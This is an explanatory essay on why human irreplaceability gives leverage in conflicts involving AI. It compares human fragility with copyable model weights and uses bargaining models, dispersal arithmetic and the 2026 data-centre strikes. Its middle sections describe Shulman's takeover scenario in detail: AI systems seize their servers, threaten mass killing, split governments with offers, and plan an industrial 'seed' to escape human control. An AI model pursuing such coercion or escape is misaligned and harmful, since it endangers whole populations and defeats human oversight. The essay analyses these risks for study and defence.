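# Human vulnerability in conflicts involving AI, and the human substitutes for backups

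## What a backup is, and why people do not have one

A backup is a stored copy that someone can use to restore the original if it is destroyed. People make backups of company accounts and family photographs, for example. An AI model, the trained program behind a chatbot or an automated assistant, is also a set of computer files. Its owner can keep copies in other buildings or countries and start the model again if the first machine burns, but nobody can do this for a human being.

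Some writers on AI risk think the difference matters a great deal in conflicts between AI systems or between AI-empowered factions. These factions are states, groups or sets of AI systems whose power in a conflict rests largely on AI. If a party cares about living people, an enemy that can reach them can extract concessions by threatening them, because they cannot be replaced. The same weapons are less of a threat to a party that cares only about things it can store. Partial substitutes for a human backup include public shelters, remote refuges, seed vaults, archives, dispersed governments and, more speculatively, the freezing or scanning of brains, but none works as well as the copies an AI developer can keep on a few hard drives.

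### What the file contains

Most of an AI backup consists of the model's weights, also called parameters: the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own servers, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains. The model in that article makes a convenient example because its weights are public. The French company Mistral AI put them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, on 29 October 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. There are about 1,050 billion of them, by the count in menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. A common storage format gives each weight two bytes, so a full copy in that format would take

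1,050,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,100,000,000,000 bytes, or 2.1 terabytes.

The rule of thumb also holds for a second model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that it has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes, which is almost exactly two bytes per parameter. A hard drive from an electronics shop can hold either model. Sending 2.1 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little under five hours.

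Many developers now store weights more tightly than that. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters in 1.56 terabytes, by Willison's figures of July 2026, or a little over half a byte each. The weights are this compact because Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with about four bits per weight, according to the company's description of the model. Others compress a model after its release. A four-bit version of Mistral Large 4 takes up about 610 gigabytes, and a firm called Unsloth has compressed the model to 233. A backup that small may be somewhat damaged, but Lautier notes in *Mistral Large 4* that there is no public measurement of what Unsloth's compression loses.

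To restore the model, the operator needs the weights, a description of how they fit together (for K3, 93 layers and 896 specialised sub-networks, of which 16 work on any one fragment of text), and software that can read it. The description and software are easy to get for a public model. The instructions on Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF* page include a method that takes one installation command and two lines of code. The hardware is the expensive part, since even the four-bit version needs four data-centre processors and the electricity to run them.

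### What a restored copy has lost

A backup preserves the original as it was on the day it was copied. Mistral, for example, offered a preview of its model on 6 October 2026 and then trained the model for three more weeks. Over those weeks, according to Lautier, its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of completing tasks by typing commands into a computer, rose from 28% to 41%. If a fire had destroyed the later version and left only a copy of the preview, Mistral would have had the weaker model and three weeks of training to repeat. The weights also do not normally record what a running copy has read or done since its training. Its conversations, notes and half-finished jobs are in other files, which somebody has to save separately.

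The lost time could matter much more to a mind with a life of its own. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious AI neighbour, Shriya, who pays for an expensive backup once a year. Shriya dies in a parachuting accident. A week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old copy, and to her it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. She has to retake her knitting course. She also has to decide whether to honour a promise, made in July, to give lectures in China. She dreads the lectures and cannot remember making the promise.

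Schwitzgebel then considers longer gaps since the last backup. If Shriya could not afford a backup for ten years, she would be restored at thirty-five as she was at twenty-five. If her last backup dates from when she was five, the restored child will probably grow into somebody quite different, which he thinks would be much more like death. He argues that death would be a matter of degree for such beings. An ordinary human death is at the far end of that scale because no copy exists.

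Two of Schwitzgebel's other cases bear on conflict. In one, firefighters can save either a human couple or Shriya and Alaleh, whose backups are seven months old. He leans tentatively towards saving the humans, and notes that always saving the irreplaceable first would make irreplaceability a source of privilege. In war it can also be a liability, because the same trait that puts a person first for rescue makes threats against them harder to ignore. In the other case, a villain deletes Shriya's backup, and she never finds out or needs it. Schwitzgebel holds that the villain has still wronged her by putting her at risk. An enemy can therefore do harm by destroying only a backup.

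### A person, a population, a civilisation

A conflict can destroy a person, a population or a civilisation, and a measure that restores one of these may not help restore the other two.

A person's death is final for that person, though children and successors may carry on the work. A population can slowly recover from its survivors. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a finished copy could immediately replace a deleted digital mind, whereas humans need nine months to produce a baby and about two more decades before that baby can be an engineer or a nurse. A civilisation is the body of knowledge, institutions, tools and working skills that a population relies on. It can break down while most of its people live, and parts of it, such as old libraries, can outlast everyone who made them. Tacit knowledge is the hardest part to store, because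 people pass it on through practice and cannot fully write it down.

For an AI model, one set of files backs up nearly all of this. Running the files once restores the model as it was when they were copied. With enough hardware, the owner can run ten thousand copies and have a workforce that is already trained, because the skills are stored in the weights. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether each copy of a digital mind would be a new person or another instance of the old one. People need a separate arrangement for each kind of loss. A seed vault protects a piece of civilisation but would not save anyone's life during an attack. A sealed refuge with a few hundred people in it might preserve the species, but everyone outside would be as exposed as before.

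But copyable minds have their own weaknesses. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) observes that an army that massacres a human population also destroys the country's economic output, while an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the hardware running and keep the output. That makes the attack more tempting. Someone who obtains an exact copy of a digital mind could also experiment on it in private until an attack works, then use that attack on every other copy.

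### The arithmetic of dispersal

The usual defence against losing something is to keep it in several places. Suppose ten sites each face a 50% chance of destruction, and that the fate of one has no bearing on the fate of another. A file held at all ten disappears only if all ten go:

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

If each site instead held a town of 10,000 people, the chance that every town is destroyed would still be one in 1,024. But each resident would have a one in two chance of dying, so the expected number of dead would be 50,000. The chance that all ten towns come through unharmed would also be only one in 1,024. A surviving town would not bring back the people killed in the others, whereas one surviving copy of the file gives its owner everything back.

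Spreading the same 100,000 people over twenty smaller towns makes the species much more likely to survive, because the chance of total loss falls to about one in a million. The expected death toll stays at 50,000, since each person still faces a 50% risk. Reducing it requires making the towns safer. If shelters or defences cut the chance of destruction at each town from 50% to 25%, expected deaths fall to 25,000.

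All this assumes independence, which is the weak point in most plans of this kind. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one event destroys several supposedly independent copies or sites. Add to the example a 5% chance of an event that hits every site at once. The chance of total loss becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%,

roughly fifty times what it was. Doubling the number of sites now achieves next to nothing.

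| Sites | Chance of an event that hits all | Chance of total loss | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 0.1% | 50% |
| 20 | none | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 10 | 5% | 5.1% | 52.5% |
| 20 | 5% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

The probabilities are illustrative, not estimates. What counts as a common cause depends on the thing at risk. For towns it might be an engineered disease or a failed harvest across a hemisphere. For AI systems, Bostrom and Shulman suggest cyberattacks that exploit a flaw shared by many systems or infrastructure they all depend on, and they think rare attacks of this sort might account for much of the expected damage. A backup site is independent only with respect to particular threats. A disk kept offline in a locked cupboard would survive a network attack that ruined every running copy, but not a fire in the building.

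### Hostages, side effects and deliberate pursuit

A hostage is someone whose safety one party threatens to influence another party that cares about them. Hostages in this sense need not be captured, so the residents of a city within missile range can be hostages while they go to work as usual. The party making the threat gains from it only while the hostages are alive and in danger. Side effects are harms to people from a conflict that is not aimed at killing them, such as hunger after an attack on ports or hospital deaths after a power cut. Deliberate pursuit is an attacker's continuing effort to find and kill survivors.

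A measure can work well in one of these situations and fail in another. Stored food works well when a supply chain breaks, but much less well against an enemy who is looking for the storehouse.

The risk also grows when the attacker keeps searching after the first attempt. Suppose each remaining town has an independent 50% chance of being destroyed in each round of searching. The chance that all ten are gone is 26% after three rounds and 73% after five. The owner of a file stored at ten sites with the same odds can copy it from any surviving site back to all ten between rounds. His risk of losing every copy is therefore one in 1,024 each round, or about 0.5% over five rounds. The difference is entirely due to how quickly lost files and lost towns can be replaced.

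Bostrom and Shulman argue that if wars and revolutions keep their historical frequency but happen at the pace of digital minds, a normal human lifetime would contain more upheavals than a person could plausibly survive. They conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace. They also suggest that some tightly coordinated groups of AI systems could have a military advantage because they would be unconcerned with individual casualties, as long as the group could eventually recover. Threatening to kill members of such a group would have little effect on it.

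### Five questions for any substitute

Shelters, vaults and archives differ too much for a single score, but the same five questions apply to all of them:

1. What does it preserve: living people, the ability of a population to regrow, or some part of a civilisation?
2. Against which attacks does it work, and does it still work if the attacker comes looking?
3. How many people does it cover?
4. How quickly does it restore what was lost?
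5. Does it weaken a threat, so that an enemy gets less by making it?

A backup of a 2.1-terabyte model file preserves the trained model up to the date of the copy. It protects against the destruction of any one site, but not against theft or a flaw that every copy shares. It covers no people. It restores the model within hours if suitable machines are standing ready. A threat to burn one data centre is much weaker once the owner has a copy somewhere else, whereas the safety of nine towns does very little to weaken a threat against a tenth, at least for anyone who cares about the people living there.

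## How human vulnerability becomes leverage in a conflict

People with trustworthy AI systems might expect to hold their own against AI systems that nobody controls. That expectation rests on an assumption that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). An unaligned AI is one that pursues something other than what people want. The assumption is that for anything such an AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something comparable and gain about as much. Christiano means flexible influence, which is useful for many purposes, as money, land and computers are. People need this kind because they have not yet worked out what they want from the future.

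"Stealing" means only copying. Game theorists use the word in a proof that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses cannot have a strategy that always wins. If such a strategy existed, the first player could copy it and have the benefit of an extra move.

Suppose people with aligned AI control 99% of the world's resources and a single unaligned AI controls the other 1%. The people could split into 99 coalitions, each as rich as the AI, and each could copy whatever the AI did. The people should then end up with about 99% of the influence, and they could get more by working together to shut the AI down.

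Christiano lists human fragility as the fourth way the assumption could fail. An unaligned AI could threaten to kill people, who may have no comparable threat to make in return because the AI may not need to keep anyone alive. People could copy the AI's investments and factories, but making the same threat would gain them nothing. An AI with 1% of the resources might therefore gain far more than 1% of the influence if those resources were enough to endanger everybody.

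In the comments on Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that people often treat this "assumption" as a goal. He argued that working towards it makes sense only if copying would give people most of what they want and is not too hard to make possible. Otherwise it would be better to prevent unaligned AI from arising, through a commanding lead or agreement among governments. Christiano replied that he had meant a premise for other arguments, and that he would welcome a separate name for the goal. Wei Dai's distinction is useful for thinking about human fragility because shelters and refuges are attempts to make the assumption truer. If they protect too few people, the case for prevention gets stronger.

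Wei Dai also objected that an AI that defers to its users may inherit their mistakes, and that the users may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that users would want such an AI to acquire flexible influence for them, and that it could take into account everything unaligned systems knew about which resources were useful. Human fragility would remain a problem even if people and their AI systems never made a strategic mistake.

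### Coercion and brute force

An enemy can kill people without gaining any leverage from it. Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, separates brute force, which takes or destroys something regardless of what the opponent wants, from coercion, which gets the opponent to give it up to avoid being hurt. Hunting down the Comanches to exterminate them was brute force, he writes, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion. He also gives the example of Genghis Khan, who early in his career had defeated enemies killed because he saw them as a danger. Later he found captives more useful alive, and forced them, including women, children and old men, to march in front of his army as the first victims of any resistance.

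Coercion works only if the party making the threat knows what its opponent values and can harm it. The opponent must also know what is being demanded and believe that complying will prevent the harm. A man who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to comply. The two sides' interests cannot be completely opposed, or the stronger side would simply do as much harm as it could. Threats of damage also fail against an opponent with nothing to lose. In Schelling's example, a motorist can bully other drivers by risking a collision, but this tactic does not work against an unmanned vehicle.

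Schelling also describes the American siege of Vera Cruz in 1847. After two days of shellfire, the foreign consuls asked General Scott for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. Scott refused because he expected pressure from inside the city to make it surrender. An attacker who relies on hostages may try to stop an evacuation for the same reason.

### Shulman's bargaining sequence

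In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman described how an AI might use threats of this kind. His scenario begins after a serious failure of computer security. AI systems have taken over the servers they run on and no longer follow instructions, but people can still destroy the buildings that house the servers.

The AI systems then demonstrate that they can kill most of the people in every country. This gives them leverage similar to a nuclear superpower's. A government that would otherwise bomb the data centres now has to consider that most of its citizens could be killed in response. The AI systems demand only that governments not interfere while they build robots and other infrastructure that could survive without human help. They also promise to treat people well, but nobody can tell whether they will keep this promise.

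Patel objected that governments would rather lose most of their people than lose all power to an AI, since a takeover is obviously what the AI wants. Shulman replied that leaders would be comparing certain death now with a promise that might be kept and a chance to catch up later. He called the threat a starting position in bargaining, which would not be enough to take over the world but could hold off many measures people might otherwise take. The threat is strongest when leaders are unsure whether the AI is lying. If they are sure that it is, Patel's objection is a good one, because by Schelling's account they would have no reason to comply.

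In the next step, the AI systems have a defence against their own weapon and give it only to those who surrender, while everyone else visibly starts to die. Instead of humanity making a single decision, each state must decide for itself whether to surrender, as must each person where people can surrender on their own. Ten countries might be able to defeat the AI together, but each has to worry that another will surrender first and leave it more vulnerable. Shulman thinks large numbers of people could surrender themselves or their states in this way.

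Rewards would divide people further. An AI might offer the most advanced technology to a country that is behind in AI, in exchange for factories or server farms, and the country could check some of the benefits immediately. If it refused, another country might accept. Patel doubted that any government, even China's or Russia's, would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman answered that the AI could combine the offer with threats against the country or its leaders personally, and could argue its case better than any human negotiator.

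He also pointed to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The Spaniards had better weapons, but they were too few to defeat the whole Aztec empire alone. They won because peoples who resented Aztec rule joined them and supplied most of the soldiers. This is decent evidence that a small outside force can conquer a divided society with the help of its own people. It is weaker evidence that the strategy would work again, because the Spaniards later subjugated their allies, and a modern government offered a similar alliance would know that.

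If governments could protect their whole populations, the AI would kill fewer people by carrying out its threat, and people who were already safe would have less reason to surrender.

### Enemies with nothing in common

Wars between states often stay within unwritten limits, but the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that a war between people and AI might not. He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. A vastly stronger system would have little reason to bargain.

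He imagines that each side chooses between limited war and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4. If both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If one side holds back and the other does not, the restrained side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. If q is the chance that the enemy holds back, limited war is the better choice when

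0.4q > 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q),

which is true when q is above 50%.

Enemies can reach that level of confidence without talking if some limit stands out to both of them. Schelling called these focal points. People who have to name the same positive number without conferring tend to pick 1. In war, a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons can be a focal point. Many such limits also depend on the two sides being alike. A government that spares enemy cities can hope that the enemy will spare its own, and each knows what it would lose by breaking the rule.

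An AI may have no cities, no territory and no clear line between soldiers and civilians, so people might have nothing similar to spare in return for their own safety. Goldstein adds that data centres may stand inside human cities, where an attack on the AI could kill many residents. This would have much the same effect as a tactic Schelling mentions from the Korean War, when North Korean and Chinese forces reportedly kept prisoners near strategic targets to discourage bombing.

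Goldstein suggests creating the missing similarities. One idea, taken from a 1955 article by the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a "price list" that pairs each human city with a cluster of computers. If the AI destroyed a city, people would destroy the paired cluster. Another is to give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, to create a border to fight over. The price list would only work if the AI minded losing the computers. With backups elsewhere, it might not mind much, so one cluster may be a poor match for one city. A threat to most of its computers would be more serious.

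### Hostages on both sides

Human factions that use AI against each other have similar things to lose, because each has a population that the other can threaten. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay reprinted in 2005, Schelling compares a standoff between two nuclear forces to an exchange of hostages. He notes that ancient rulers who hated and distrusted each other exchanged real hostages and drank wine from the same glass. The arrangement gave each ruler a reason to keep the peace without requiring trust.

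He therefore concluded that a weapon that can devastate a country but not destroy its missiles may be safer than one that can destroy them, because it gives neither side much reason to strike first. Hostages on both sides can thus make war less likely, although the harm is enormous if war breaks out anyway.

The peace also depends on rulers caring about the citizens their enemy holds hostage. A ruling group that relied on AI for its soldiers, factories and tax revenue might lose little when its citizens died. An enemy that still valued its own citizens would have more to lose. The number of deaths threatened also matters, even in a democracy. Schelling observes that fear of a few casualties was not going to coerce Churchill during the early bombing of London in 1940. The government saw the raids as a problem of disrupted transport and frightened workers.

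### When AI systems fight each other

Rival AI systems have some reason to avoid fighting, because a war would weaken both and leave any third system better off, as Shulman told Patel. But he thinks the prospect of mutual destruction may deter them less than it deters people. Developers constantly create and delete copies of a model during training, so the goals that training produces are unlikely to centre on any one copy's survival. To recover, a group of AI systems would need only a few surviving copies and the equipment to rebuild an industrial economy. That equipment would have to be far more compact than today's supply chains, so this part of his argument depends on technology that does not exist yet.

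Shulman suggests that AI systems with such a site could use weapons of mass destruction against everything outside it. People could die without anyone bargaining over them. An AI could target them to deprive its rival of human workers, and they could also die from side effects.

People would be hostages in this war if one of the AI systems valued them. An aligned AI with a population to protect would face the same threats as a human government. The more reliably it put people's safety first, the better those threats would work. Systems that didn't value people could still use them as hostages against others, for example by threatening a city until its government, which presumably values the residents, handed over a power station. The government would then be a party to the conflict.

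People become hostages in a conflict involving AI only if somebody with something to concede cares about them, an enemy can reach them, and a concession offers some hope of saving them. In a war between people and AI, the decision-makers will almost certainly care, because they are in danger themselves. But an AI that wanted everyone dead would be using brute force, and no concession would save anyone.

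### Putting figures on the leverage

James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, offers a model that can be used to estimate what a threat is worth. Fearon, a political scientist, starts from the fact that war is costly. Both sides would do better to agree on a settlement beforehand and save themselves the cost of fighting. In his example, two players are dividing $100. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth

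0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30

to each player, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that.

In general, let p be A's chance of winning, and let cA and cB be the costs of war to A and B as shares of the prize. A would rather accept any share above p − cA than fight, and B would rather give A any share below p + cB than fight. The bargaining range lies between p − cA and p + cB.

Goldstein uses a simpler version, in which war destroys a fixed proportion of the prize whoever wins. That works when the two sides are similar. Human fragility makes the costs of war differ between the sides, so modeling it requires a separate cost for each, as in Fearon's version.

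The figures in the rest of this example are illustrative. A is a human side, and B is an AI with copies of its weights in several safe places. The prize is worth 100, and each side would win a war half the time. War would reduce A's payoff by 30, of which 20 is for deaths and 10 is for the risk of extinction. It would reduce B's payoff by 5. A's share can then be anywhere from 50 − 30 = 20 to 50 + 5 = 55. A refuge that removes only the extinction risk raises the bottom of the range to 30. Protection that also halves the deaths raises it to 40.

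| Protection for A | Cost of war to A | Lowest share A accepts | Highest share B allows A | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | 55 | 37.5 |
| Refuge only | 20 | 30 | 55 | 42.5 |
| Refuge, and half the deaths prevented | 10 | 40 | 55 | 47.5 |

How much A gains from protection depends on who sets the terms. If B can make a final offer, A gets the bottom of the range, and each improvement in protection is worth 10 to A. If A can make the final offer, it gets 55 with or without a refuge. If they settle at the midpoint, each improvement is worth 5 to A.

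Fragility can also help a weak enemy. Suppose A has a 95% chance of winning, with the same costs as before and no protection. War is worth nothing to B, because the costs cancel out B's small chance of victory. But A would accept any share above 95 − 30 = 65, so B could get as much as 35 without fighting. Christiano's 99 coalitions would have the same problem, because wealth does not make their members easier to replace.

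If B also stood to lose 30 from war, and the odds were even, A's share could be anywhere from 20 to 80. The midpoint would return to 50, and both sides would have a lot to lose by failing to agree, which is the situation in which Schelling's hostages help to keep the peace.

Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, which matters a lot if the prize is the long-run future. If the prize becomes ten times as valuable to A while the value A puts on present lives stays the same, the deaths count as a loss of only 2 on the same scale of 100. The extinction risk might still count as a loss of 10, since an extinct humanity would lose the larger prize too. A would then accept 38 without protection and 48 with a refuge, and halving the deaths would add only 1 more. Someone who cares mostly about distant generations could therefore think that a refuge had dealt with most of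 the threat, but people outside the refuge would have good reason to disagree.

### Why the two sides might fight anyway

Two sides may fail to reach a bargain even when some bargains would leave both better off than war. If both of Fearon's players are certain of winning, each thinks war is worth $80, so no division of the $100 satisfies both. Even rational leaders can disagree about their chances when each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. Goldstein expects such disagreement to be worse between people and AI, because they would have no earlier wars with each other to learn from and nobody knows how to convert an AI's test score into its chance of winning a war.

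Protection can make a disagreement about who would win more dangerous. Suppose A and B each believe that they have a 60% chance of winning. Without protection, A will accept as little as 30 and B will concede up to 45, so they can still settle. A refuge raises A's minimum to 40. If protection also halves the deaths, A's minimum rises to 50, and no settlement is better than war for both sides. This is one version of the worry that civil defence upsets deterrence. But the refuge and the reduction in deaths together cut A's losses in a war from 30 to 10, so the chance of war would have to triple before A's expected losses returned to their old level.

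Fearon's other main explanation is that one side may be unable to commit to a deal. Shulman's AI asks people to leave it alone while it builds, and it gets stronger as it builds. Suppose people have a 50% chance of winning now but only 5% once the building is finished. After that, B would give them at most 5 + 5 = 10, while fighting now is worth 20 to them even without protection. They should fight now unless they can trust the AI to give them more than 20 later, when it will have no need to. Goldstein sees the same problem in any agreement about an off-switch or an AI's right to improve itself, because the agreement would change which side was stronger.

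Powell (2006) argues that wars that seem to happen because the thing in dispute cannot be divided are also commitment problems. *War Is in the Error Term* criticizes Fearon more broadly, arguing that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon's model is therefore a better guide to how protection changes the terms on offer than to whether a war will happen.

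The most doubtful figure in the example is the 5 that the AI would lose by fighting. If it still relied on power stations and factories that people ran, it might lose 40 by fighting, and people could then demand as much as 90.

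## What AI systems themselves depend on

Christiano noted that values held in machines rely on complex infrastructure, and that this reliance may be a greater or smaller liability than people's reliance on ecosystems. He did not assume that an AI would be safer than people in a war.

An AI stops as soon as it loses electricity, but somebody can restart it a year later from the same files, whereas a person without water dies within days and can't be revived. While the AI is off, it can't defend itself, and whoever still has working computers decides whether it ever runs again. An AI that loses a war to people might exist only as files on a stored hard drive.

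The comparison also depends on the weapon. An engineered disease would kill people and leave the servers intact, although the servers would soon need people to repair them. A long blackout would stop the AI first and then kill people, since cities need electricity for clean water and hospitals. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, discusses the possibility that a certain type of complexity makes a society fragile enough to cause a catastrophe. People and AI systems would both be exposed to that, but people have something simpler to fall back on, while modern AI models can't run without computer chips. Farming communities fed themselves for thousands of years without a power grid, though such farming could feed only a fraction of the people alive now.

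### What a stored model needs before it can act

Disks are cheap, as Carl Shulman told Patel, but a running model also has to fit into the fast memory attached to its processors. Shulman discussed a future model with 80 terabytes of weights. The leading chips at the time of the interview, in 2023, had 80 or 160 gigabytes of this memory each, so with the smaller chips a single copy would need

80 terabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 1,000 chips.

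Today's public models are much smaller. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would fit on ten of the larger chips, which somebody could hide in an ordinary office. An AI in hiding could also train a smaller model to imitate it, and Shulman points out that a model for controlling military equipment doesn't need most other knowledge. But a few chips can do only a little work at a time, and an AI that wanted to design weapons and direct an army would need many more.

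New chips come from a few places. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Taiwan as central to AI chip production and compares the strategic importance of chips to that of uranium in the nuclear age. It recommends building more factories elsewhere because a conflict over Taiwan could interrupt the supply. An interruption would affect AI systems that need new chips as well as human customers.

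The chips then need a building with a great deal of electricity, cooling and network capacity. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the security researcher Connor Martin says data centres have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet. The planners of Stargate UAE, an AI project in the United Arab Emirates, originally wanted a campus of ten square miles. Martin argues that such sites are hard to defend because they are large and cannot move, and hard to replace because they take so much money and labour to build. Mint's *Decoded* explains that damage to the power distribution or cooling can shut down a site even when its servers are intact.

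### The strikes of 2026

Data centres have come under attack in the wars in the Gulf and Ukraine. Flora's *Data center, non solo energia e acqua* dates the first strikes to 2 March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the Emirates and another exploded near a third in Bahrain. The company reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from the fire-fighting systems, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). The United States and Israel also attacked data centres in Tehran linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to a Bloomberg report cited in UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*.

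Amazon divides each of its regions into "availability zones", each with one or more data centres, so that a service can survive the loss of one zone. In Bahrain, the March strike damaged one zone, and disruption to a second in April took the whole region offline. According to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, the company said in September that the damage was more than its design could withstand. It could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. This was a common-cause failure, because the zones were separate enough to survive a fire or a power cut but all within reach of the same enemy. Most customers had already moved their work to other regions, many by restoring backups.

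A Ukrainian company, MiroHost, had prepared for an attack by reserving computers in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. When a Russian strike destroyed its Kyiv data centre on 23 September, only about one customer in twenty suffered, according to Stokel-Walker, in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*

Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the five large data centres run by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. One of them, at Kaluga, had a capacity of 63 megawatts and more than 3,800 server racks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. Yandex confirmed that several modules there were completely out of operation. A person familiar with the company's systems told the news site The Bell that Yandex could absorb the loss of one data centre, would have serious problems after losing two, and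 might be unable to run its core services after losing three, as reported in UA.NEWS's *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. Drones hit six of twelve large data centres across Yandex, VK and Sberbank in October, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026).

The sites at Sasovo and Vladimir housed three supercomputers that Yandex used to train AI models. Yandex did not disclose the condition of the machines after the attacks, UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* reports. The article repeats a claim by the publication T-invariant that the cooling system, which draws in outside air, sucked soot into the servers. By this account, cleaning them could take half a year and replacing the ruined processors could take years. There is better evidence that replacements would be hard to get.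 The cybersecurity researcher Oleg Shakirov told Politico that Russia has to import most of the equipment, despite sanctions and high demand worldwide, Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă* reports.

A copy of the weights in another country would have protected Yandex's models but would not have replaced any chips. The strikes therefore suggest that an AI with good backups can lose most of its ability to act without losing any of its memory. They are weaker evidence about the most advanced systems. Russia is by one estimate three to five years behind the leaders, so Martin expects the strikes to have little effect on the global AI race, and nobody has yet bombed a leading laboratory's main training site.

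They also hurt many people who had nothing to do with AI. Russians had trouble making payments, sending emails and finding their way around. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes attacks on data centres as a threat both to AI and to the services people rely on most. If an AI shares its computers with banks and hospitals, people cannot attack it without also harming themselves.

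### A base that could rebuild industry

Shulman replies that an AI indifferent to losing single copies might accept a war that destroyed nearly everything it runs on. Patel compared such an AI to an ant colony, whose workers readily die to protect the queen because she carries the genes forward. The AI's equivalent of the queen would be what Shulman calls a seed, an isolated site from which it could rebuild industry.

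He imagines something like a very advanced 3D printer, less efficient than today's specialised factories but flexible enough to make what it needed. The seed must at least produce more parts than it loses to decay. Suppose 10% of its machinery wears out each year. If it can make new machinery equal to 8% of its stock each year, it shrinks by 2% a year and has half left after about 34 years. If it can make 15%, it grows by 5% a year and doubles in about 14 years. At that rate, growing a thousandfold would take about 140 years, and any people who survived the war could rebuild in the meantime. A seed that doubled every year could grow that much in about ten years.

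It also has to make every kind of part, because a single missing one can stop the growth. Imagine a base that can make everything except chips. It starts with 10,000 of them and 10% fail each year, so after *t* years it has

10,000 × 0.9ᵗ

left. Shulman's 80-terabyte model needs 1,000 of the smaller chips, and the base would drop below that number after about 22 years. A larger stockpile would help less than one might expect. Doubling it to 20,000 would add fewer than seven years.

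People have less of this problem. They can raise children with land, seed and hand tools, and those children can eventually build better tools. This is slow, but it has worked before, and no AI can do anything comparable.

Shulman himself calls the seed "a very extreme technological demand". Chip factories rely on huge supply chains, and with present technology the base would have to be very large, which would presumably make it easier to find and destroy. Russia's position after the Yandex strikes suggests how far off such a seed is. A country of more than 140 million people, with its own mines, steelworks and engineers, cannot easily replace an American processor that went on sale in 2020. Six months after the strikes, even Amazon, which can buy from suppliers all over the world, could promise its customers in Bahrain only a further update in early 2027. Robots do much of the work inside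 modern factories, but people still build and repair those factories, and no factory can make all of its own machinery.

Shulman discusses engineered organisms that could do physical work or computation under an AI's control. Because living things copy themselves quickly without factories, a base made partly of such organisms might need far less equipment. He leaves open whether this is feasible, and says he has mostly emphasized methods that need less new technology because public discussion has neglected them.

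### Threatening a rival's machines

As long as AI depends on large data centres, people can threaten those centres. Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this vulnerability. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

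Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state racing to build it would endanger every other state if it lost control of the system, and might be able to dominate them all if it kept control. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it is finished. If every government understands this, none can expect to win such a race, and each has less reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the superpowers are already in this situation.

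"Superintelligence Strategy" describes how a state could escalate its attacks on a rival's AI project. It might begin by spying on the developers, then steal the weights or secretly degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centers' cooling systems or nearby power plants. After that it could bomb them, though the paper presents this as probably unnecessary. The last step would be a broader conflict, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

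A state could try to protect its AI project by building the data centre underground, but by one estimate this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Adding more chips later would be very hard. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction or infiltrate it afterwards using hackers or insiders.

Under this proposal, governments would keep the standoff stable by making clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and agreeing not to fortify their data centres. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. The aim is for states to deter each other by threatening computers instead of citizens, so new data centres would be built far from cities, where an attack would not kill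 people living nearby.

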